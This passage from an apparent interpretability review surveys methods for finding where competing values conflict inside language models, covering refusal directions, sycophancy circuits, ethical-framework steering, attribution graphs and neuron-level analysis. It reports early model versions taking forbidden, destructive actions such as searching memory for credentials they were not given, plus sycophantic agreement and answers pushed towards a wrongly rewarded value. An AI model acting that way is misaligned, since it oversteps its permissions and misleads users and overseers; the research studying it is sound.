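Interventions earlier in the network had much larger effects. Erasing the false norm from the activations at its own tokens before layer 24 raised Qwen's rate of resistance from 47.0% to 76.5%, while erasing it after layer 36 raised the rate to only 54.5%. So by layer 34, much of the norm's influence had probably already spread to other tokens and directions. The feature reflected the coming answer, but many other directions carried the same information, and changing one left the rest in place.

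In Llama and Gemma, blocking the answer from attending to the norm restored the knowledge that the norm had overridden. Among scenarios that Llama answered correctly when given only the country, resistance rose from 25.5% to 88.9%. No single feature predicted resistance well in these two models (the best reached AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.66), so a search limited to individual features would have missed this intervention.

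### Taking a refusal direction apart

A feature can also completely control something narrower than the behaviour of interest. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked three small models about facts they were unlikely to know. Qwen3-1.7B either made up an answer or refused, and its refusals usually opened with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". These refusals admit ignorance, so they concern honesty, not harmful requests.

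A probe on the last layer was 7.4 percentage points more accurate at separating upcoming refusals from wrong answers than the best predictor that used only the question. Kazei then used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features. These features corresponded to styles of speech: hedging about the present moment, official language, politeness, apology, and the word "as", which began most refusals.

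The model had answered 30 of the test questions wrongly. Pushing along the direction of the "as" feature made all 30 answers start with a refusal opening, but only about a third ended as refusals. The others began with "As of 2024" or something similar and then stated a supposed fact. Kazei got the same one-in-three rate by writing the opening words into the answer without changing any activations. The feature therefore controls the first word, and ordinary text generation determines what follows.

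The best predictors of refusal were again not the most effective at changing the model's output. The "as" feature was active before every refusal but also before 49% of the wrong answers, and three other features distinguished the two outcomes better. The apology feature was active before 97% of refusals, but pushing along its direction produced no apologies. The probe had been fitted to separate refusals from wrong answers, yet changing the first word took about twice as strong a push along its direction as along the "as" feature's. A direction optimised to make a refusal opening more likely needed the weakest push.

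Kazei's breakdown into styles of speech is tentative because the autoencoder accounted for only half the variation in the activations, and its developers had trained it on the base version of Qwen, before instruction training. The gap between openings and full refusals also varied by model. In Gemma 2 2B, a very strong push turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals, but pushes no larger than the activation itself turned only 30% to 40%.

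The same could happen with the Dana prompts, where the quick measure covers only the first word. If a feature turns "Yes" into "No", the model might still write "No, although I can't discuss her health", or correct itself in the next sentence.

### When amplifying a feature has the opposite effect

Amplifying a feature that is active during a behaviour can suppress that behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos Preview describes early versions that sometimes took forbidden or destructive actions to finish a task. In one case, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. When researchers amplified that feature, the model searched much less and often refused outright.

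Anthropic found that such features encouraged the action in some contexts and inhibited it in others. One explanation is that the features represent that an action breaks a rule. They are active when the model breaks the rule, but strengthening them can lead the model to stop. A researcher who identified such a feature by its activity alone and switched it off to make the model safer might have made the model less safe.

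Directions that predict a behaviour sometimes also control it. In the same model, directions for calm emotions such as "peaceful" were more active than usual just before destructive actions, and steering towards them made those actions more common. Directions for frustration and careful thinking were less active than usual before destructive actions, and steering towards them made those actions less common, apparently because it led the model to deliberate more.

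### Feature rivalry

Some researchers have tried to find competition between features directly from their correlations. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, calls two features rivals if one tends to be active on prompts where the other is not. At two layers of Gemma-2-2B, rivalry was stronger on factual questions to which the model gave varied answers.

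A negative correlation between two features is weak evidence that they compete. Features for football and cinema would be negatively correlated if most questions were about one or the other, even if neither feature affected the other. In the steering test, adding the difference between two rival directions changed 20% of answers, compared with 14% for a random direction. The test was at layer 10, which was not one of the two layers with a significant difference. It also counted any change in the output, whether or not the answer switched from one rival's to the other's. A related score predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability the model assigned to its top token. The questions were about facts, so the study provides no evidence about values.

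### Answer thrashing

In some training transcripts, a model switches back and forth between two answers for many lines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls this "answer thrashing". In its main example, the correct area of a triangle is 24 cm², but training rewarded 48 because the problem was mislabeled. The model repeatedly works out 24 yet keeps writing 48. At one point it writes "I keep writing 48 by accident", and it gives 48 as its final answer.

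Anthropic traced the answer "48" back through the network's features and found a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. A second tool, which translates activations into sentences, described the state at that point as recognising a classic problem whose standard answer is 48. Both results suggest that the model had memorised the answer before it started calculating. A more direct test would be to switch off the "say 48" feature and check whether the model then answered 24.

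Other features were active during the thrashing itself, including one for panic and anxiety, one for self-deprecating remarks about mistakes, and sometimes one for frustration. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress in the text, so it is not a reliable marker of conflict. Anthropic averaged Claude Mythos Preview's activations over 40 examples and found that activations along directions for emotions such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong answer and returned to normal once it recovered. This timing suggests a reaction to the error, but it does not show whether these directions help prolong the thrashing.

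Answer thrashing is a conflict inside the network, but hardly one between values. Honesty and helpfulness both call for answering 24. The push towards 48 is specific to one memorised problem, whereas a value would affect responses to many different requests. The later system card weakens the argument that the model values whatever training rewards, and that this value conflicts with honesty. It reports thrashing over variable names in code, and attributes the behaviour more broadly to memorised sequences, with wrong labels as only one cause. It estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts.

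The closest parallel is the competition between stored facts that *Where Knowledge Collides* examined. Thrashing also resembles interference, since the difficulty lies entirely in the network. A version involving values would need a more general pattern: a model might repeatedly reason that Dana's wishes come first, then disclose her illness anyway, across many requests it could not have memorised.

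## Tracing the conflict through a circuit

A feature can predict how a conflict will end without affecting the result, because the conflict was settled at an earlier step. To look for that step, researchers trace each consideration through the network to see when it reaches the answer, which components carry it there, and where it overrides another.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, did this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. They used multiple-choice science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on its own but wrongly once the user had stated a wrong opinion. At the last token of the prompt, they copied the residual stream from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, and calculated

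recovery = (Δ(patched) − Δ(opinion)) / (Δ(plain) − Δ(opinion)),

where Δ is the logit of the correct letter minus that of the user's letter. A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. Patching an early layer did nothing, because later heads brought in the opinion anyway. Recovery began to rise around layer 12, so the opinion had started to reach the last token by then.

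For comparison, the researchers removed the opinion and swapped the letters of the correct answer and a wrong one, so that the correct letter changed for a legitimate reason. Recovery then stayed near zero until layer 17. The opinion therefore arrives about five layers before the model retrieves an answer.

A few early attention heads carried the user's opinion, and probes could read the user's answer from them but not the correct one. The late heads carried whichever answer the model was about to give. Ablating a small number of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and reduced accuracy only slightly, although more heads carried the opinion in Mistral and Gemma. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer.

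In the telephone example, head B's contribution to the output outweighs head A's. Here the user's opinion acts earlier, by redirecting the heads that retrieve an answer. A search of only the late layers would have found these retrieval heads, which the model also needs to answer correctly.

### Convergent-Divergent Routing

Yuan and colleagues looked for the places inside a language model where its processing of two ethical frameworks diverges. Deontology judges an action by duties and rules, and utilitarianism judges it by its effect on everyone's welfare. In their method, Convergent-Divergent Routing, they looked for layers where the model uses the same attention heads for both frameworks but different feed-forward neurons, then blocked the route from those heads to one framework's neurons. They tested it on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Yi-1.5 6B, which are all old models now.

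The search has three steps:

1. Probe every attention head, much as Ma and colleagues did to find their value heads. The labels come from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. One set of 18,200 examples asks whether an action is acceptable from a deontological perspective, and another of 13,700 asks which of two situations is more pleasant from a utilitarian one. Keep the heads whose predictions correlate with the labels above a threshold, which was 0.4 in Llama.
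2. Take the vector that the final matrix uses to compute the logit for the first token of "deontology". Score each neuron by the inner product of this vector with the neuron's input weights, and keep those well above the layer's average (half a standard deviation in Llama). Repeat with "utilitarianism".
3. Call a layer a branch point if the two frameworks share at least one head and their lists of neurons differ enough.

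If A(U) and A(D) are a layer's utilitarian and deontological heads, and C(U) and C(D) its neurons, the condition for a branch point is

A(U) ∩ A(D) ≠ ∅ and J = |C(U) ∩ C(D)| / |C(U) ∪ C(D)| < τ.

J is the overlap ratio that Tanwar and Atanasova used for reward models, and it equals 1 only if the lists are identical. Yuan and colleagues set τ to 1, so any difference between the lists was enough for a layer to qualify as a "branch point", and 25 of Llama's 32 layers did. A branch point in these experiments is therefore little more than a layer with a head that both sets of probes can read.

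The neuron lists are no more selective. In any bell-shaped set of scores, about 31% lie more than half a standard deviation above the average. In Llama, the method selected 30.6% of neurons for utilitarianism and 30.3% for deontology. About 9.9% were on both lists, compared with the 9.3% expected if the lists were independent. Two words unrelated to ethics might produce the same pattern.

### Gating the losing path

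If the user wants utilitarian reasoning, the method calculates the neurons' activity twice at each branch point, once normally and once without the output of that layer's shared heads. Neurons that are only on the deontology list get the second value, and the rest keep the first. In Llama, this affects about a fifth of the neurons in a layer. These neurons still receive everything that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, including the output of earlier shared heads.

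Yuan and colleagues tested the gate on 495 everyday dilemmas from the website Reddit. The prompt told the model to give a verdict and then a one-sentence reason that opened by naming a framework, as in "From a utilitarianism perspective". The score compares the probabilities of the two framework words after "From a":

U = p(utilitarianism) / (p(utilitarianism) + p(deontology)),

using the first token of each word. The table gives the average of U.

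| Model | No gating | Deontology gated | Utilitarianism gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

Five of the six changes are large and in the intended direction. The exception is Vicuna with deontology gated, where U fell by 20 points when it should have risen, although the paper describes this as a milder response. The paper compares its method with other ways of steering, but a more basic control would be to gate the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

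### The smallest update for a chosen balance

Gating has only two settings. For finer control, Yuan and colleagues recorded the residual stream at each branch point while the gated models answered 14,167 other dilemmas. They then looked for the direction *w* with the largest ratio of

variance along *w* with deontology gated / variance along *w* with utilitarianism gated.

This direction, scaled to length 1, is *u*, for utilitarianism. The direction with the smallest ratio is *d*, for deontology. The ratio measures spread, so it is the same for *w* and −*w* and does not show which way along *u* is more utilitarian.

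An activation *h* gets two scores, k(u · h) and k(d · h), where *k* is a positive constant. The user chooses weights α(U) and α(D) that add up to 1, and the method looks for an update Δ that makes the scores match them. If the scores are treated as logits, the ratio of the two probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between the scores. The requirement is therefore

k(d − u) · (h + Δ) = log(α(D) / α(U)).

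Writing a = d − u, this becomes

a · Δ = b, where b = log(α(D) / α(U)) / k − a · h.

Many updates satisfy this equation. Any part of Δ at right angles to *a* makes the update longer without changing a · Δ, so the shortest solution is a multiple of *a*. Substituting Δ = ca gives c|a|² = b, and hence

Δ = (b / |a|²) a.

Suppose k = 1, *u* and *d* are at right angles (so |a|² = 2), and a · h = 0.5, a slight lean towards deontology. For a balance of 80% utilitarianism, log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39, so b = −1.89 and Δ = −0.94a. The new value of a · h is −1.39, as required.

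Like Che and Wu's steering, this update overwrites the activation's component along one line, which erases anything the dilemma contributed to that component. The formula guarantees a balance only between the two scores at that layer, so its effect on the answer has to be measured.

Across eleven settings from 0% to 100%, the average gap between the requested balance and the measured U was about 2 percentage points in Llama, 5 in Vicuna and 9 in Yi. Stating the weights in the prompt gave an average gap of 15 points in Llama. In Vicuna, the researchers had to combine the update with the gate to reliably distinguish settings above 50% from those below.

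Yuan and colleagues checked the steered models for side effects by testing them on school mathematics, trivia and translation between French and English. Scores were mostly stable, but dropped noticeably for Vicuna and Yi near the fully deontological setting. GPT-4o rated the coherence of steered answers at 4.9 out of 5 for Llama, 4.6 for Vicuna and 4.1 for Yi. The gate also made Yi break the required answer format in 11% to 15% of cases, compared with about 1% for Llama.

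### Ethical frameworks or vocabulary

The method selects neurons by their closeness to the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism", and the main score is the probability of those same words. Blocking neurons tied to a word could make that word less likely without changing the moral reasoning. The first token of "deontology" may also be a fragment that many unrelated words share. The answer format adds to the doubt because the model gives its verdict before naming the framework, and the score leaves out the verdict.

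Yuan and colleagues had people judge whether the reason matched the named framework in 100 answers each from Llama and Vicuna. It did in 81% of Llama's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. This rules out the possibility that steering changes only the label. But a model that has just written "From a utilitarianism perspective" will usually continue with something that fits, just as Kazei's model usually continued as its opening words suggested.

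The method also worked on a second benchmark, DailyDilemmas. Llama's average U there was 42.7% without gating, 67.9% with deontology gated and 5.8% with utilitarianism gated. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on one collection of dilemmas, but the effect could depend on vocabulary, since the score still used the framework words.

A smaller test in the paper's appendix is more informative. Llama had to choose, with a single letter, between a principle of never violating rights or duties and one of maximising welfare, and neither option named its framework. At settings of 80%, 50% and 20% utilitarianism, it chose the welfare principle in 88%, 47% and 13% of 495 runs. The directions therefore seem to affect more than two words. However, every run used the same question with the welfare principle as option B, so a push towards the letter B would give the same result. The test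 also used the fine-grained update and not the gate alone.

Swapping the letters would be an easy improvement. A stronger test would compare the models' answers to dilemmas where the frameworks conflict, without naming either framework in the prompt. Researchers could check the branch points by selecting neurons with two unrelated words, such as "geology" and "astronomy", and seeing whether gating those neurons still changes the answers.

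### Attribution graphs

Convergent-Divergent Routing assumes a fork and looks for layers that fit it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, which start from one answer to one prompt and work backwards.

The method needs a more readable copy of the network. Its main part is a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features. In the version Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later feed-forward layers. They replace all the feed-forward layers with these features and fix the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each token) at their values from the original network's run on a given prompt. They then add error terms for whatever the features fail to reconstruct, so that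 the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the strength

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t),

where a(s) is the source's activity and w(s → t) is the weight that connects them. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. In an invented graph for the prompts about Dana, a feature that promotes "No" might receive +3.0 from a feature for telling the truth, −1.2 from one for Dana's wishes and +0.4 from error terms, for a total of +2.2. Unlike a list of active features, the graph shows that the feature for Dana's wishes works against "No" at this step.

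A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. The smaller graph is a hypothesis about the original network, which they test by strengthening or suppressing features in that network.

### A default refusal that a familiar name suppresses

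One of the clearest examples of one path overriding another involves whether a model admits ignorance. In work that Ameisen and colleagues summarise, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is obscure, and the model apologised for not being able to answer. The researchers used the graph to trace the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which are on by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers "Basketball".

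Interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

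The same circuit may explain some false answers. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the name was familiar. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features until the model apologised instead. An honest model would admit that it doesn't know, but recognising the name can switch off the path that would produce that admission. A path that is switched off adds nothing to the final logits, so a search for opposing contributions to the output would miss it.

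A system prompt can strengthen a similar path. Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, told the same model that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model said it didn't know, although it answered correctly without that instruction. In the graph, features for speaking as a child boosted an "I don't know" path. Kauvar studied a single graph and presents the circuit only as a proposal.

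### Harm pressure in multiple-choice questions

Fixed attention patterns are a serious limitation when the important step is where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not why it attended there.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. Before normalisation, the score that determines how strongly a head at one token attends to another is

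score = x · W y,

where *x* is the residual stream at the token doing the attending (the query side), *y* is the stream at the token it may attend to (the key side), and *W* is a matrix specific to the head. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for bias and error. In the question about the war, one such pair consisted of a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer and a feature for a correct answer. This pair raised attention to the correct option.

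Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used this method to study a conflict between harmlessness and giving a correct answer. They wrote 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, an effect they call harm pressure. A model that consistently gave the wrong answer on purpose would score near zero, so it looks more like the statement disrupted the model's choice than like the model successfully deceived the user.

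Of the three explanations considered, interference with the attention heads that select answers fitted best. If the harmful framing had changed which option the model treated as true, the "correct answer" feature should have moved to the wrong option, but it remained stronger on the right one in about 93% of cases. If a late layer had reversed a correct choice, the heads should still have favoured the right option, but they often attended more to the wrong one.

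The interference came from a feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect", which is normally active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. On the query side of the answer-selecting heads, this feature interacted with harmful-content features on the key side and lowered attention to the tokens where those features were active. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature. The correct option therefore seems to lose attention because it looks harmful, even though the signal that it is correct is still there.

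| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No statement of harmful intent | 100% |
| Harmful intent | 48.1% |
| Harmful intent, "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
| Harmful intent, wrong option made to look more harmful | 81% |

Suppressing the feature only on the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same effect as suppressing it everywhere. This strongly supports a route through attention, because a general loss of caution would not depend on those heads. The heads also fit the definition of a conflict site, since the influences of correctness and harm meet there and changing one of those influences changes the answer.

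The account is incomplete. Making the correct option look less harmful did not reliably restore the answer, possibly because many features and layers contribute to detecting harm. Error terms also interacted with the "refuse and redirect" feature in ways the researchers could not explain. The base model, before instruction training, scored 100% even with the harmful statement, but which part of later training caused the change is unknown. Anthropic asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

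The two-option format may also matter, because a model that can decline openly does not have to choose between helping with harm and giving a false answer. When users described medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, the model openly redirected them. The researchers found signs of a similar interaction in these cases but did not study them in the same detail.

### What the graphs miss

Kamath and colleagues' method explains the score for each token, but tokens also compete for a head's attention, and researchers still have to find the important suppressing effects by hand. Many graphs do not include attention scores, and the open-source tool used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still takes attention patterns as given. For the prompts about Dana, a graph without these scores could show that the diagnosis influenced the answer, but not why a head attended to the diagnosis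 instead of her wishes.

Error terms can hide the start of a path. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the request's tokens were error terms. The researchers could see refusal features at the start of the answer but could not trace what had activated those features.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they don't show a value that another path has completely suppressed. The researchers found the suppressed "can't answer" features by comparing the Batkin and Jordan prompts. Comparing prompts would also suit value conflicts, where a feature might be active under the privacy clause and inactive under the honesty clause.

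Interpreting even a complete graph requires knowing what its labels mean. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both seemed to represent green, but only one of them changed the model's answer about the colour of grass when suppressed. The other mainly affected numerical colour codes. They could tell the two apart by which later features each one influenced. Similarly, one feature labelled "privacy" could affect discussions of privacy law, while another with the same label could affect whether the model reveals a diagnosis.

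The copy may also work differently from the network it imitates. Ameisen and colleagues found that a disturbance had fairly similar effects in the two after one layer, but the differences grew over later layers. Long paths are therefore less certain than short ones. The circuit a search finds can also vary with the comparison prompt and the measure of success.

A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the model uses the same mechanism without it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, found a small circuit that carried the effect of steering Qwen2.5-7B away from sycophancy. But changing only the component along the steering direction reproduced less than a third of the difference between the model's sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour under ordinary instructions. Similarly, gating that makes Llama favour utilitarianism does not prove that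 the unmodified model chooses between ethical frameworks at those layers.

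## Choosing between neurons, features and circuits

Researchers can look for the conflict in the prompts about Dana by examining single neurons, directions and sparse features, or whole circuits. The choice affects how much work the search takes and what researchers can miss.

| | Neurons | Directions and SAE features | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No extra training | Low for a direction; an SAE needs training for each model | Often hours of human work per prompt |
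| Labels needed | Prompts for each value, or a pair that differs in the conflict | Labelled answers for a direction; for an SAE, only to choose among features | A few prompts, but no labelled answers |
| What it can miss | Anything attention heads do | Earlier causes, and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct | Inactive parts, and often why a head attends where it does |
| Direct editing | Yes, in the weights or during a run | Mostly during a run, by steering | Only through its parts |
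| Explains or predicts | Predicts, until an intervention shows an effect | Often only predicts | Explains the prompts traced, if interventions agree |

The main drawback of circuits is that they take a long time to read. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic, reports that reading one takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Features are quicker to use once someone has trained the dictionary, but they can predict an outcome without controlling it, as Qwen's resistance feature did. Neurons take the least effort to use and are the easiest to edit, but for several years most researchers considered them too muddled to be worth reading.

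### Why the field left neurons

Early studies found many neurons that respond to unrelated things. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls the most famous one, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

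The leading explanation was superposition, in which concepts share neurons. Suppose a network stores three concepts in two dimensions, as arrows 120° apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, measuring along either of the other arrows gives −0.5, and later layers can ignore negative values. When two are present at that strength, measuring along either of their arrows gives only 0.5, so the scheme works only if concepts that share neurons rarely occur together. Each dimension also responds to at least two of the concepts. If real networks work like this, researchers have to separate the concepts before studying them, so the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

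Superposition implies that some neurons respond to several concepts, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that such neurons can also occur without it. For example, two neurons can store two concepts by having one encode their sum and the other their difference. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

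### Circuits built from neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether circuits made of neurons need more parts than circuits made of SAE features. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The measure *m* is the logit of the correct form minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit *C*, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with averages and calculated

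faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(M) is the result for the intact model and m(∅) the result when every node has its average activity. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. They also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest, where the ideal result is 0.

To choose the neurons, they compared two prompts, *x* and *x′*, that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. Each neuron *v* gets the score

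(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v.

The gradient comes from a copy of the network in which linear approximations replace the nonlinear steps. Computing it takes one backward pass, while the older method used for comparison took ten.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, matching SAE features. Features did better in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output instead of the activity of its neurons. Circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times as large as circuits built from neuron activity.

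The count of 200 neurons is small partly because the averages preserve whatever the test sentences have in common. These neurons carry the difference between singular and plural, while many others keep the model producing English. The same method would suit the prompts about Dana, where the two runs could differ only in the priority clause. However, choosing between privacy and honesty may involve more neurons than choosing a verb form.

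Arora and colleagues also asked Llama for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 of these with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group produced the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activity of one neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. But choosing 23 neurons by hand could make the explanation look neater than it is, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

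### The claim that neurons are already clean

Cammarata argues in an October 2026 essay that the field misread its original evidence. Neurons in modern models can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and each sign is called a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

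Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also retrained the old image model at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary architectural improvements. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original.

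The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to hats with his slogan and to people related to him.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many small feed-forward blocks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss on text by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

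AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, activity simulated from the description undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description such as "medical privacy" could pass even if the neuron responded to any mention of illness. A study of values would also need passages about illness that don't involve privacy concerns.

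inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Goodfire test had also left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. This does not refute the claim that individual neurons have clear jobs, but it does mean that a larger model gives researchers more neurons to explain.

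The loss figures also come from ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the field set out to explain problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. Close conflicts between values are probably rare in ordinary text too. Activations too weak to matter in most text could still decide such a conflict.

### What a neuron adds

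Two posts of 23 November 2026 from Anthropic's Fellows Program study neurons through their outputs. A neuron always adds the same vector, so researchers can ask what that vector means as well as what activates the neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the J-lens to interpret these vectors. This tool, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), shows which concepts a model is poised to put into words.

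One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on questions about the author of the Gospel of John. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron seems to respond to unrelated topics. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network when moved to other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

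The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, with no further training or labels. The chosen neurons mostly identified harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The steering result is the most relevant to someone editing a model, because they can permanently change a neuron's output by rescaling one column of a weight matrix.

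### What a shared neuron might carry

These results change how to read a neuron that appears on the lists for two values. In the earlier invented example, neuron S responded to text about privacy and text about honesty, but not to neutral text. If neurons are crowded mixtures, S might add

w = p + h,

where later layers use *p* only for privacy and *h* only for honesty. Suppressing S would then damage both values, but an edit that removed only *h* would leave privacy alone. The overlap would be an accident of limited space, which belongs to the packing term in Young's formula, and a wider network might avoid it.

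If neurons mostly represent one thing each, S more likely adds a single piece of information that both values need, such as that a question concerns somebody's personal affairs. Splitting S's output then cannot weaken one value without weakening the other. Suppressing S would make the model worse at noticing that the question is personal, so it might neither protect Dana nor recognise that a false answer about her is serious. A measure of conflict could fall for that reason alone, just as removing head C shrank both pushes without resolving the conflict.

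Ablating whole neurons cannot distinguish between these accounts. When Tanwar and Atanasova zeroed the neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness, scores fell on both kinds of task, which we would expect under either account. A more informative test would be to remove parts of S's output one at a time and see which later neurons change. If the later neurons for privacy and honesty depend on different parts, S is a mixture.

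The sign of a neuron's activity also matters, because the same neuron might contribute to privacy when its activity is positive and to honesty when it is negative. A list that ignores the sign would count this as one shared neuron. Setting it to zero would remove both contributions, whereas blocking only its negative activity would remove just the contribution to honesty.

Values could still interfere with each other even if the neurons were clean. Training for privacy could make neuron S active on every question that mentions a person, including harmless ones, which would disturb other values that depend on S. The remedy would then be to correct when S is active rather than to untangle what it adds.

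### One direction with four effects

Measuring a conflict between values by the angle between two directions assumes that moving further along a direction means more of the same concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples to both assumptions in common language models.

In one experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to learn one vector *v* and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding *v* to the activations at each strength steered the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, he learned two vectors that each steered the model well towards their own task, but adding them together steered it towards an unrelated third task.

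The angle between two value directions is limited evidence of how the values interact in behaviour. In the heads that harmlessness and honesty shared, Ma and colleagues found average angles close to 90°, which suggests that the two values are nearly independent there. But later layers may respond to the vectors in ways the angle does not predict. For example, two directions at right angles could each work as intended alone but produce a refusal when added together. Even directions at 150° could barely affect each other's behaviour at the strengths that occur in normal use.

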